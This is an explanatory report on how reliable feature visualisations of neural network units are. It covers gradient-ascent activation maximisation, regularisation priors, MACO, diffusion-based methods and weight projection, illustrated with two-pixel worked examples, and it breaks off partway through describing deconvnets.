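# How reliable are visualisations of what a neural network unit responds to?

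## What is a unit's preferred input?

Feature visualisation is a family of methods for drawing an image that shows what one part of a neural network responds to. An image network passes pixel values through many layers of small computing elements and outputs, for example, the name of the animal in a photograph. Training sets the elements' weights, and nobody chooses what the ones in the middle compute, so people have to find out afterwards what each one does. Interpretability is the field that studies this, and one of its older methods is to draw the image that gives a single element its highest output.

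*Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) treated finding a unit's preferred input as a search through all possible images. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) called the method "one of the most promising and developed research directions" for making networks interpretable, but added that it would never give a full understanding by itself. For *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues built networks whose pictures had nothing to do with how the networks process ordinary photographs. The disagreement matters in practice because some researchers have proposed using such pictures to audit models, that is, to check a trained model for concepts or dependencies it should not have.

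### Units and activation functions

A unit is a single neuron of a network, or a channel of a convolutional layer. A neuron takes a list of numbers x, which are either pixels or the outputs of the layer below. It multiplies each by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant called the bias. The result is the pre-activation, z = w·x + b. An activation function g then turns z into the unit's output, its activation, a = g(z).

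Feucht and Bau (2024) work through a small example in *Neuron Interpretation*. The inputs are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and one neuron has the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. With no bias, its pre-activation is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. The activation function leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so the activation is also 0.666. Another neuron in the same layer has the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, so its pre-activation is about −3.02 and its activation is 0.

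In a convolutional layer, a small set of weights called a filter slides across the image and computes the same kind of weighted sum at every position, producing a map of activations. As Feucht and Bau note, some researchers call the whole map a neuron, while others call it a channel and use "neuron" for one position in it. Olah and colleagues could visualise either, but mostly visualised channels. The difference does not affect the argument below, since at any one position a channel is also a weighted sum followed by an activation function.

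Neural networks need activation functions because a linear function of a linear function is also linear (Hammad, 2024, *Deep Learning Activation Functions*), so a hundred purely linear layers would do no more than one. Three activation functions matter for what follows.

The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−z), is an S-shaped curve that rises from near 0 when z is very negative, through 0.5 at z = 0, to near 1 when z is large. The tanh function is the same curve rescaled to rise from near −1 to near 1, passing through 0 at z = 0. The ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), is the function from the worked case. It is zero up to z = 0, then rises in a straight line without levelling off. According to Hammad's history, the sigmoid was the usual choice in the early 1990s and tanh by the end of that decade, and ReLU had overtaken both by 2017.

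### Saturation

An activation function is saturated where it is almost flat, so that a change in the pre-activation z hardly changes the activation. The function's derivative measures how flat it is. The derivative is s(1 − s) for the sigmoid, where s is the sigmoid's output, and 1 − tanh²(z) for tanh.

| Pre-activation z | Sigmoid output | Sigmoid slope | Tanh slope | ReLU slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
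| −5 | 0.0067 | 0.0066 | 0.00018 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | corner (0 to 1) |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 0.071 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0066 | 0.00018 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 0.000000008 | 1 |

Raising the pre-activation of a sigmoid unit by 1 increases its activation by 0.23 if the pre-activation starts at 0, by about 0.004 if it starts at 5, and by about 0.00003 if it starts at 10.

The threshold for saturation is a convention. Lillo and Cheney (2025), in *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning*, count a unit as saturated when the absolute slope falls below 0.001. By this definition, a sigmoid unit is saturated once the magnitude of its pre-activation exceeds about 6.9, and a tanh unit once it exceeds about 4.1. A sigmoid unit with a pre-activation of 5 is therefore not yet saturated, although its slope is already about 38 times smaller than at 0. ReLU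 saturates only on the negative side and does so abruptly, because its slope is exactly 0 for every negative pre-activation and exactly 1 for every positive one.

A unit that is saturated at one input may be fully responsive at another. Saturation is not rare. In *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, Glorot and Bengio (2010) tracked the activations of sigmoid networks as they learned to recognise simple geometric shapes. In a network with four hidden layers (the layers between input and output), the top hidden layer's activations fell almost immediately to near the sigmoid's lower limit of 0 and began to rise only around the hundredth pass of training. With five hidden layers, they never recovered. Tanh networks also saturated, but starting with the layer nearest the input.

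Glorot and Bengio cared about this because training sends an error signal backwards through the network, and each unit multiplies the signal by its slope. Improving a picture step by step requires a gradient from a unit back to the pixels, which is multiplied by the same slopes.

### When the weights are the answer

A unit's preferred input is the input that gives it its highest activation within some stated limit. Without a limit, doubling the contrast of a good image would double the unit's weighted sum, so there would be no best image. Erhan and colleagues fix the image's norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values.

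For a unit that reads the pixels directly, the preferred input is ρw/‖w‖, which is the unit's own weight vector w rescaled to the permitted length ρ. This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which w·x can never exceed ‖w‖‖x‖ and, for non-zero vectors, reaches this value only when x points in the same direction as w.

For example, a unit might take a two-pixel image as input and have weights (3, −4) and no bias. Pixel values are measured from mid-grey, so negative numbers are dark. The weight vector has length 5, so among images of length 1 the preferred input is (0.6, −0.8), a bright pixel beside a dark one, which gives a pre-activation of 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. The pre-activation is 3 when only the left pixel is bright, at (1, 0), 4.95 for an even split, at (0.71, −0.71), and −1.4 when both pixels are bright, at (0.6, 0.8). The unit is a two-pixel edge detector, and a drawing of its weights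 shows the edge.

Gradient ascent changes an image in small steps, each in the direction that raises the unit's output fastest. The gradient of 3x₁ − 4x₂ with respect to the pixels is (3, −4) at every image, so gradient ascent produces the same picture as plotting the weights.

Applying a sigmoid, tanh or ReLU to the weighted sum changes little, because none of these functions decreases as the pre-activation rises. Paria, Santara and colleagues (2016), in *Visualization Regularizers for Neural Network based Image Recognition*, use this to give w/‖w‖ as a closed formula for the preferred input of any first-layer unit. This solution is unique with sigmoid or tanh, but may not be with ReLU. For example, if the two-pixel unit has a bias of −6, its pre-activation is at most −1 for images of length 1, so its activation is 0 for all of them and no image is preferred over another.

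Saturation also does only limited harm at this stage. If the two-pixel unit is a sigmoid unit with a pre-activation of 5, the gradient shrinks from (3, −4) to about (0.020, −0.027), which slows the climb but doesn't change its direction. The older literature can be confusing here, because Erhan and colleagues write "activation" for what this report calls the pre-activation, the sum before the activation function. Both quantities have their maximum at the same image (ReLU ties aside), but the pre-activation is easier to climb because it doesn't saturate.

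The choice of limit on the input changes the preferred image a good deal. Suppose that each pixel may lie anywhere between −1 and 1, with no limit on the image's overall length. The best image for the weights (3, −4) is then (1, −1), with a pre-activation of 7. The weights (30, −1) would give the same image, because only the signs of the weights affect it. Two pictures of one unit can therefore differ simply because they were made under different limits.

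### Why this breaks with a nonlinear layer in between

If a linear layer of units sits between the pixels and the unit of interest, everything above still holds, because one can multiply the two sets of weights together. This is no longer true when the layer has a nonlinear activation function, as another two-pixel example shows.

Suppose one ReLU unit has weights (1, 0), another has weights (−1, 0), and a unit above them adds their activations with weight 1 each. The first lower unit is active when the left pixel is bright and the second when it is dark, so the upper unit responds to any departure from grey in the left pixel. It has two preferred inputs of length 1, (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Multiplying its weights by those of the lower units gives (1, 0) + (−1, 0) = (0, 0), a blank image. Gradient ascent finds a correct answer, which is (1, 0) if the starting image has a bright left pixel and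 (−1, 0) if it has a dark one.

The gradient now varies from image to image, because each lower unit contributes its weights in proportion to its slope at the current image. A saturated unit contributes almost nothing. A product of weights does not include these slopes, but Erhan and colleagues noticed that, for a unit above one sigmoid layer, the gradient points roughly along that product as long as the sigmoid layer does not saturate. There is no simple formula for such a unit's preferred input either. Because of this, Paria and colleagues, who wanted to train networks towards smoother pictures, applied their method only to the first hidden layer.

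### Three kinds of evidence

Someone who wants to know what a deeper unit does can consult three sources.

The simplest method is to collect top-activating images by running a dataset through the network and keeping the images on which the unit's activation is highest. These are real photographs, and images further down the ranking show what activates the unit only a little, which Olah and colleagues consider a big advantage. But somebody has to decide how many images to keep and what they have in common, and Erhan and colleagues complain that it is hard to see by inspection which part of each image was responsible. For example, if the top images are all aeroplanes, the unit may respond to wings or to blue sky.

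Synthesised images come from gradient ascent on the pixels. They don't contain a dataset's coincidental correlations, so Olah and colleagues think they separate what causes a response from what merely occurs alongside it. But one run usually yields only a single, very extreme example.

One can also plot a unit's weights without a dataset or a search, by first multiplying them back through the earlier layers. The blank-image case above used this method and exposed its weakness, which is that the calculation ignores the activation functions.

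Geirhos and colleagues advise always combining synthesised images with other evidence, such as dataset samples. They also warn that this may fail, since a network's top-activating images can be manipulated too.

### What "reliable" can mean

People who argue about whether these pictures are reliable are often asking different questions. There are at least three, and the later sections cover them in the order given here.

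A visualisation method may not find the true maximum of a unit's activation. For a deeper unit, the activation can have many peaks, and gradient ascent may stop on a low one or stall where the gradient is close to zero. A projection of the weights may miss the peaks altogether.

Even a perfect search for a unit's maximum would not settle whether that maximum describes the unit's behaviour on ordinary images. Geirhos and colleagues ask what a person could predict about any other image from the images at which a unit is highest and lowest, together with both values. For neural networks in general, this information does not guarantee any prediction, not even whether the activation will be nearer to the top or the bottom of its range. More surprisingly, the same is true for a plain weighted sum of two or more pixels.

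That seems to contradict the linear case above, but the two cases limit the input differently. Geirhos and colleagues let every pixel range from 0 to 1. Suppose one unit computes 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and another computes 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂. Both reach their maximum of 1 at (1, 1) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 0), so they have identical pictures. Yet at the image (1, 0), the first gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1. With a limit on length, a person could have told the two units apart, but only if they already knew that the units were linear, and we don't have such knowledge about a deep unit.

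In their written definition, a method is unreliable if one can change a unit's picture without changing the unit's behaviour on relevant data. The formula beside it describes the converse, in which two units have the same picture but behave differently. In both cases, the picture fails as a guide to what the unit does on photographs.

A person or a program usually summarises the image in a few words, and other people then use those words. Olah and colleagues show a unit whose synthesised image has eyes and downward-curving edges, which might suggest that it detects the tops of dogs' heads. When they generated several different images for the same unit, some had no eyes and one had edges that curved upwards. Fur texture was a better description, and the dataset images were broadly consistent with this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture were close enough to dog fur to activate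 the unit. The first image was still a valid maximum of the unit's activation, so the error would have been in the label "dog head".

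## How does gradient ascent draw a unit's preferred input?

Training a network keeps the images fixed and adjusts the weights. Activation maximisation does the reverse: it keeps the weights fixed and adjusts one image until a chosen unit responds as strongly as possible. Erhan and colleagues wrote the problem as

x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ,

where h(x) is the unit's pre-activation for the image x and ρ is the permitted norm. This takes the unit's own activation function out of the search, but the activation functions in the layers below can still flatten the gradient.

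### The procedure

The search starts from a random image with pixel values between 0 and 1. Backpropagation, also used in training, computes the gradient of the unit's pre-activation with respect to each pixel. Each step adds a small multiple of this gradient to the image, then rescales the image to the average norm of the images in the dataset. The process repeats until the pre-activation barely rises. The user chooses the step size and the stopping rule. Erhan and colleagues found that one step size worked for all the units in a layer.

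The previous section described a two-pixel unit that responds to any departure from grey in the left pixel. Suppose the search for its preferred input starts at (0.6, 0.8) with a step size of 0.5. The gradient there is (1, 0), so the step leads to (1.1, 0.8), and rescaling to length 1 gives (0.81, 0.59). The next two rounds give (0.91, 0.41) and (0.96, 0.28). The activation rises from 0.6 to 0.81, 0.91 and 0.96, and approaches 1 as the image approaches (1, 0).

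Erhan and colleagues let pixel values go outside the range of real images, because restricting them to between 0 and 1 gave worse pictures of units trained on handwritten digits. They wanted pictures that a person could read like first-layer filters, even if the dataset could not contain such images.

### Nine starts per unit

They tried the method on deep belief nets, in which each layer learns a probability model of the layer below, and on stacked denoising autoencoders, in which each layer learns to restore its input from a corrupted copy. Some networks learned from 2.5 million distorted versions of MNIST handwritten digits (28×28 pixels), and others from 100,000 patches of natural images (12×12 pixels).

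For each unit, Erhan and colleagues ran the search from nine random images and kept the result with the highest activation. Most runs led to roughly the same pattern and similar maximum activations, even in the third hidden layer. Some of the third-layer pictures looked like pseudo-digits, and others like corners. The agreement between runs surprised the researchers, because nothing guarantees that a third-layer unit has only one peak. They wrote that either they had been "consistently lucky" or the units of these networks tend to have a single dominant peak.

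The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the starting pixels lay between 0 and 1. In the two-pixel case, every such start has a bright left pixel, so all nine searches would end at (1, 0) and miss the unit's other preferred input, (−1, 0).

They also checked whether each pattern was specific to its unit. They fed each unit's best pattern to the network and recorded the activations of all the units, correcting for those that respond to almost everything. The strongest responses mostly came from the unit the pattern was made for. This may not hold in larger networks. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, point out that an image that maximises a classifier's output for "hartebeest" is likely to raise the output for "impala" too, since the two antelopes look alike, and the "impala" output can even end up higher.

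On patches of 20×20 pixels, the searches no longer converged on one maximum. Erhan and colleagues suspected that the method had worked earlier because the digits and smaller patches were simple enough, and doubted that a higher-layer unit would have a simple picture for larger images. They expected convolutional networks to help.

### Why larger networks give noise

Plain gradient ascent on a modern image network usually produces fine noise that the unit responds to strongly. Nguyen and colleagues show such an image for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet dataset. CaffeNet classifies the image as a bell pepper, though no person would. The noise has a high frequency, meaning its brightness rises and falls every pixel or two, whereas most of the contrast in a photograph comes from changes over larger areas.

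Nobody has fully explained the noise. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues suspect that it comes from strided convolutions, where the filter moves several pixels at a time, and from pooling, which merges neighbouring values. A filter that is three pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time covers every other pixel twice and the rest once. The gradient therefore tends to alternate between larger and smaller values along each row and column, forming a checkerboard that gradient ascent adds to the image at every step. Each further layer of this kind can add its own pattern. Consistent with this, *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) reports that plain ascent gave clear pictures for early convolutional layers of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, where the gradient passes through few layers.

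The number of pixels also matters. A colour image of 224×224 pixels has 150,528 values. If a unit computed a plain weighted sum with weights of 0.01 or −0.01, changing every value by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign would raise the sum by about 15, yet a viewer would hardly notice the change. Adversarial examples, images with small changes that make a network misclassify them, work in a similar way. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) attribute the noise to this sensitivity to small changes.

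This noise meets the definition of a preferred input, since it is an image of the permitted norm that produces a very high activation. Getting a readable picture requires changing the problem so that such images no longer score highest. Any such change is a prior, an assumption about what images look like that doesn't come from the unit, so the finished picture depends on both the unit and the prior.

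### Penalties and random transformations

The oldest remedy is to subtract a penalty, so that the search maximises h(x) − λR(x), where R(x) measures how unnatural the image is and λ sets the penalty's strength. A common choice for R is total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the image slightly at every step has a similar effect.

For the two-pixel edge detector with weights (3, −4), the total variation is the difference between the two pixels. Without a penalty, the best image of length 1 is (0.6, −0.8), which gives a pre-activation of 5. With λ = 1 it is (0.55, −0.83), which still shows the edge. With λ = 3.5 it is (−0.71, −0.71), two equally dark pixels with no edge between them, and the pre-activation drops to 0.71. So in a picture made with a strong smoothness penalty, the coarse shapes and colours can come from the unit, but a lack of fine detail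 is not evidence that the unit ignores it. Olah and colleagues also criticise these penalties for removing genuine edges along with the noise. A bilateral filter, which smooths within regions and preserves the edges between them, reduces this loss of edges.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, put this in terms of probability. The image that maximises h(x) − λR(x) is the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(h(x)) · exp(−λR(x)). The second factor doesn't depend on the unit, so the penalty acts as an unstated assumption about which images are likely.

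Another remedy is to transform the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive the transformation build up. A checkerboard of single pixels turns into its own negative when it moves sideways by one pixel, so its contributions cancel out over many random shifts, while a dog's ear survives them. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues ran 2,560 steps, and at each one they shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. The prior here is that small movements don't matter, so if a unit depends on exact position or on a pattern one pixel wide, the picture won't show it.

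Researchers still use these remedies. *Probing the Probes* (2025) describes high-frequency artefacts from unregularised ascent and uses random rotation, scaling and cropping to counter them. *SALVE* (2025) combines random transformations with penalties on total variation and large pixel values. It applies them to the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. Gradient ascent can maximise such a feature exactly as it maximises a unit.

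### Searching over waves instead of pixels

Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Olah and colleagues adjust these waves instead of the pixels, scaling them so that broad waves change more easily than fine ones. They also separate the colour channels, which are strongly correlated in photographs.

In principle, the scaling doesn't change which images are maxima. It changes the direction of each step, and so which maximum the search reaches and how soon. But the searches hadn't converged even after thousands of steps, so the picture shows only the point each search had reached. Olah and colleagues couldn't tell whether the scaling merely speeds up the climb or also acts as a prior, though it reduced the noise even on its own. The distinction matters little for an unfinished search, because either way the scaling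 has favoured broad shapes independently of the unit.

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that this method stops working on newer networks. They averaged the frequency content of pictures the method produced for all 1,000 ImageNet classes in a vision transformer, and found far more high-frequency energy than in ImageNet photographs. Older networks such as VGG didn't show this. Their method, MACO, fixes each wave's magnitude at its average over natural images and adjusts only the phases. It needs just two random transformations, cropping and added noise.

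Six other classifiers recognised the resulting pictures much more often. For example, VGG16 assigned 90% of MACO's pictures of ResNet50V2's classes to the intended class, compared with 20% for the 2017 method. In a test with 174 participants, MACO's pictures also helped people predict the networks' responses. But the readable pictures are far from the maximum, as the results for FlexiViT, a vision transformer, show. In the table, the class score is the pre-activation of the output unit for a class, and the FID measures how far the pictures are from photographs.

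| Method | Class score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| MACO with crops and noise | 5.05 | 208.1 |
| MACO without crops | 8.18 | 299.2 |
| MACO without crops or noise | 11.7 | 324.5 |
| 2017 method with transformations | 3.22 | 259.0 |
| 2017 method without transformations | 12.4 | 312.5 |

With either method, the most natural-looking pictures reached less than half the class score of the least natural ones. A person who sees only a natural-looking picture sees an image that activates the unit moderately, compared with the others the method can produce.

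In a MACO picture, the balance between broad and fine structure comes from ImageNet and is the same for every unit. The unit influences only where the waves line up to form edges and shapes. If a unit responds best to a fine grating of parallel stripes, MACO can't draw only the grating, because nearly all of a grating's energy is at one frequency. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a picture may have to depart from the frequencies of natural images to be informative about a model, especially about spurious features.

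### Priors learned from photographs

A stronger prior comes from a generator, a network that has learned to turn a short code into a realistic image. Nguyen and colleagues describe a version with a code of 4,096 numbers. The search adjusts the code h to maximise the unit's activation for the generated image G(h), and the gradient passes back through both networks. Every step changes the image as a whole, and the search can reach only images that the generator can produce.

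These pictures have natural colours and whole objects, whereas earlier methods scattered bits of bell pepper across the image. But it's hard to tell whether the unit responds to the whole pepper. The unit's response is used only to select among the images the generator can produce, so the generator determines nearly everything else about how the picture looks. The unit may respond only to shiny green skin, with the generator adding the rest because it has learned that such skin belongs to peppers.

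Diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise in many small steps, have now taken over this role. *DEXTER* (2025) leaves the diffusion model unchanged and searches for a text prompt whose images excite the chosen units. This limits which images it can find, since a prompt can hardly describe a texture for which there are no words. Zhou and colleagues avoid prompts by adding the gradient of the unit's activation to the image at each denoising step. They also draw samples instead of looking for a maximum, because the most probable image can be atypical. For example, if we assume only that images are smooth, the most probable image is completely uniform, which hardly any photograph is.

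Zhou and colleagues compared their method, EnergyDPS, with MACO on 100 sparse-autoencoder features of the image model DINOv3, at similar activation levels. Four people and two AI models rated from 1 to 4 how clearly each set of four pictures showed a shared idea. The people's ratings averaged 2.92 for EnergyDPS and 1.92 for MACO. The features have no known correct descriptions, so these clarity ratings can't establish that the pictures are right. They also warn that a natural-image prior may favour plausible pictures and miss unnatural patterns that the model uses.

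In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) search for an image that produces a similar spread of activations in the earlier layers to a set of reference images, rather than one that maximises the activation. For an inner unit, the reference images are its top-activating image patches. To compare two spreads, they sort both lists of activations and pair them by rank. Suppose a channel detects wings and has the activations 0, 0, 1 and 9 at four positions of a reference image with one wing. A picture full of wings might give 8, 8, 9 and 9. The paired differences are 8, 8, 8 and 0, so the average squared difference is 48, and the search will remove the extra wings, which plain activation maximisation would have kept.

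The results are much easier to recognise. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, named the right class for 67% of VITAL's pictures of ResNet50's classes, close to the 69% for real photographs and far above MACO's 13%. VITAL also performed better in a study with 58 people. But the references for a class unit are random photographs of that class, so the pictures should be expected to resemble it. A unit that had learned something odd about the class could still get a normal-looking picture.

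The references also bring back coincidental correlations from the dataset. If a unit detects beaks and most birds in the references stand on grass, matching the activations would draw grass too. Görgün and colleagues therefore weight each activation by its estimated contribution to the unit. How much grass this removes depends on how accurate the estimates are.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and passes a list of numbers for each patch through its layers. Each layer has an attention part, in which the patches exchange information using further lists called keys, queries and values, and a feed-forward part, which processes each patch separately. One entry in any of these lists, taken across all patches, acts as a channel.

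Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, maximised the sum of one entry over all patches, using total variation, random shifts, colour changes and noise. For keys, queries and values, they got high-frequency patterns that looked much the same in early and deep layers. For the feed-forward part, they got readable pictures, with edges and textures in early layers and objects in later ones. In the model they used most, each patch has 3,072 numbers in the middle of the feed-forward part and 768 everywhere else. Ghiasi and colleagues hypothesise that each entry in the shorter lists has to represent several concepts, which would explain the unreadable pictures.

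They put each picture beside the unit's top-activating images and a map of where in those images the unit was active. The picture for one fifth-layer unit looked like gravel. The photograph that activated it most showed a lizard on a pebbly road. From that photograph alone, the unit could have been detecting lizards, but the map was bright on the pebbles and dark on the lizard.

Zhu and Cangelosi used a search over waves to compare a vision transformer with three convolutional networks. All four gave red and black spots for the ladybird class, but the transformer's pictures were more diffuse. The researchers attributed this to attention spreading information across the whole image. The search method may be the cause instead, because Fel and colleagues had found that it lets high frequencies through in transformers. Unless the method works equally well on both networks, a difference between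 their pictures is not good evidence that the networks themselves differ.

### Why one picture can hide other maxima

Some units respond to several kinds of image. Nguyen and colleagues mention a CaffeNet unit that responds to both human and lion faces. They note that searches from different random images still often end in similar pictures, which leaves the other kinds hidden. Generators don't solve this by themselves, because the pictures from the 4,096-number code varied little and resembled the unit's nine top-activating photographs.

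Olah and colleagues make several pictures at once and add to the objective a diversity term that increases as the pictures differ more from one another. They compare pictures by which channels of a layer are active together, a measure of style borrowed from programs that imitate painters. In the classifier GoogLeNet, this produced different kinds of balls for one unit, and cats, foxes and cars for another. The second unit is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things, and a single picture would have given little evidence of this.

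The term can also produce different pictures for a unit that has only one preferred input. The edge detector with weights (3, −4), for example, has only one preferred input of length 1, the edge at (0.6, −0.8). Suppose we draw two pictures of it by maximising the sum of their pre-activations minus 5 times the cosine of the angle between them. The best pair is (0.99, 0.12) and (−0.39, −0.92). The first shows a bright pixel beside a nearly grey one, and the second shows two dark pixels. Neither looks like the edge. For the unit that responds to any departure from grey in the left pixel, the same objective gives (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which are both real maxima of the unit's response.

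The activations distinguish the two cases. Each of the edge detector's two pictures has a pre-activation of 2.5, half of what a single picture reaches, while both of the other unit's pictures reach the maximum of 1. Olah and colleagues saw such side effects, including eyes that appeared only because the pictures had to differ. Nguyen and colleagues add that nobody knows how different the pictures should be or how to measure the difference.

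One can also sort the training images into groups and start a search from the average of each group. This finds kinds of image that a search from random noise would rarely reach, without having to force the pictures to differ. But the starting points all come from the dataset, so the searches may still miss a maximum far from all the training images.

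## How can a unit be drawn from the network's weights?

One can plot a first-layer unit's weights, also called its filter, directly as an image. A second-layer unit has one weight for each first-layer unit, and a plot of these weights would show nothing recognisable. Weight projection multiplies each first-layer unit's filter by the corresponding weight and adds up the results.

### Adding up filters

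Lee, Ekanadham and Ng (2008), in *Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2*, drew second-layer units in this way. If the rows of a matrix W are the first-layer filters w₁ to wₙ, and v is the unit's list of weights, the picture is

v′W = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … + vₙwₙ,

where the prime means that v is written as a row. To draw a third-layer unit, one repeats the calculation with the second-layer pictures in place of the filters.

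The network was a deep belief net with two hidden layers, trained on 14×14-pixel patches of natural photographs. A penalty during training kept each unit inactive on most patches. The first-layer filters became edges at various positions and angles. Most second-layer weights ended up very small and only a few were strongly positive or negative, so each weighted sum of first-layer filters depended mainly on a few of them. The resulting pictures of second-layer units showed contours, corners and junctions.

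Lee and colleagues could check some of these pictures against the units' actual responses, because they also wanted to compare the network with V2, an area of the visual cortex. They showed the network pairs of lines at many angles and recorded each unit's response. All four units they describe in detail responded most when the lines lay along the unit's strongest filters. This supports the method, but only for a favourable group of units. The test images were all line figures, and they had first excluded units that responded most to random blurry patterns.

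In *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations*, Lee, Grosse and colleagues (2009) extended the method to a third layer. When the network was trained on photographs of one category, such as faces or cars, the second-layer pictures showed parts of the object and the third-layer pictures showed most of it. They also measured how well single units could pick out their own category among faces, cars and motorbikes, on a scale where 1 is perfect. In the network trained on faces, first-layer units averaged 0.39 and third-layer units averaged 0.95. The third-layer units were therefore selective for faces, which fits their pictures. This selectivity is weaker evidence that the details of any one picture are accurate, since a sum of face parts may look like a face even if some of the weights are misleading.

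### What the sum leaves out

Erhan and colleagues named three weaknesses of the method: it is unclear how many filters to keep at each layer, the discarded filters may matter, and the sum leaves out the nonlinearities between layers.

Suppose a unit takes input from five ReLU units, which take input from a two-pixel image. One of the five has the filter (1, 1) and connects to the upper unit with weight 1. The other four have the filter (0, 1), so they respond only to the right pixel, and each connects to the upper unit with weight −0.3. The upper unit's pre-activation is then max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 1.2 max(0, x₂). Among images of length 1, its preferred input is (1, 0), which gives a pre-activation of 1.

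| Filters kept, strongest first | v′W | Rescaled to length 1 | Pre-activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.57 |
| 2 | (1, 0.7) | (0.82, 0.57) | 0.70 |
| 3 | (1, 0.4) | (0.93, 0.37) | 0.85 |
| 4 | (1, 0.1) | (0.995, 0.10) | 0.98 |
| 5 | (1, −0.2) | (0.98, −0.20) | 0.78 |

With only the strongest filter, the picture shows two equally bright pixels. It leaves out the four small weights, which together outweigh the large one, so it doesn't show that a bright right pixel lowers the response. Keeping every filter makes the right pixel dark, which is also wrong. The lower units are ReLUs, and the four with small weights already output 0 when that pixel is grey, so darkening it only reduces x₁ + x₂. Darkening it would raise the response if the lower units were linear.

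Keeping four filters gives the best picture, but only because dropping the fifth happens to offset most of the error from ignoring the ReLUs. There was no way to choose four without already knowing the answer.

Erhan and colleagues kept 100 filters per unit, a number they chose by eye. On the second layer of a deep belief net trained on handwritten digits, the sums of these filters seemed to show only parts of the patterns that activation maximisation found, and activation maximisation gave sharper pictures. The researchers had no objective measure for this comparison. Comparing how strongly each picture activates its unit would favour activation maximisation, which searches for pictures that activate the unit strongly.

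They also warned against judging a network by its first-layer filters. One of their deep belief nets, trained on natural images, had unpromising filters without the usual clean edges. Activation maximisation on its second layer still produced edges and gratings, and they wrote that they might have dismissed the network if they had looked only at the filters.

### Expanded weights

In a modern convolutional network, people usually project a unit's weights back by only a layer or two. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues did this for InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) in *Visualizing Weights* (2021). They multiplied the weights of adjacent layers and called the result expanded weights. They computed this product by replacing each nonlinear operation with the closest linear one and taking a gradient, so they didn't have to handle the weight matrices directly.

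The result is a small map for each channel of the earlier layer, showing where in the image that channel raises or lowers the later unit's pre-activation. Voss and colleagues put a picture from activation maximisation beside each map to indicate what the earlier channel detects. Reading the diagram therefore depends on activation maximisation, and a misleading picture of an earlier channel also misleads the reader about the later unit.

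One example is a unit that combines several detectors of black-and-white as opposed to coloured regions. The direct weights show only this combination. Expanding them by one more layer shows that the detectors together detect an absence of colour in the centre. Expanded weights also help with bottleneck layers, which squeeze many channels into a few to save computation. Channels in a bottleneck are often polysemantic, so it can be clearer to skip them and show the connections to the wider layer before.

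The method fails on boundary detectors. These units respond where fine texture meets a smooth region, whichever side the texture is on. They take input from two sets of lower units, one for each arrangement. A texture channel that excites one set at a given position inhibits the other, so the products of the weights cancel and texture appears to have no effect on the unit in the expanded weights. The same kind of cancellation produced the blank image in the two-pixel case of the first section, but here it occurs in a trained network.

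Voss and colleagues suggest several remedies. One can find the largest gradient that any image produces between the two units, look at the gradient for a particular image, or collect the gradients for many images and sort them into typical cases. All of these need a search or a dataset, which weight projection was supposed to avoid.

Lee's problem of how many filters to keep also remains. Voss and colleagues usually look at the largest weights and say they don't know how much the many small ones contribute. *Visualizing Weights* also shows expansions over several layers, which tend to form smooth shapes like the electron orbitals in chemistry textbooks. It isn't clear what these shapes mean.

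Work on language models suggests one reason why small weights are hard to interpret. According to *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), networks represent more features than they have units by spreading each feature over several units, which is called superposition. This makes the units polysemantic, so a single weight doesn't have a single meaning. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models with most weights forced to be exactly zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. Many of the remaining neurons matched natural concepts and had connections that a person could follow. Lee's pictures were readable for a similar reason, since each of his second-layer units also had few strong connections. A method that works on such networks may still fail on ordinary ones.

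### Projecting back through one photograph

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, took the missing information about the nonlinearities from a real photograph. They pass the photograph through the network, choose one activation in a layer, set the rest of that layer to zero and send the chosen value back towards the pixels. The network that does this is a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet. It repeats three operations at each layer:

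1. Unpooling reverses max pooling, in which a network keeps only the largest activation in each small block. If a block contains 0.2, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.4, the network passes on 0.9, and the deconvnet records that this value came from the second position. On the way back, it puts the returning value there and zeros in the other three places. Zeiler and Fergus call these records switches.
2. Rectification replaces negative values with zero, since the activations of ReLU units are never negative.
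3. Filtering multiplies each value by the unit's weights and adds up the results, as in Lee's method.

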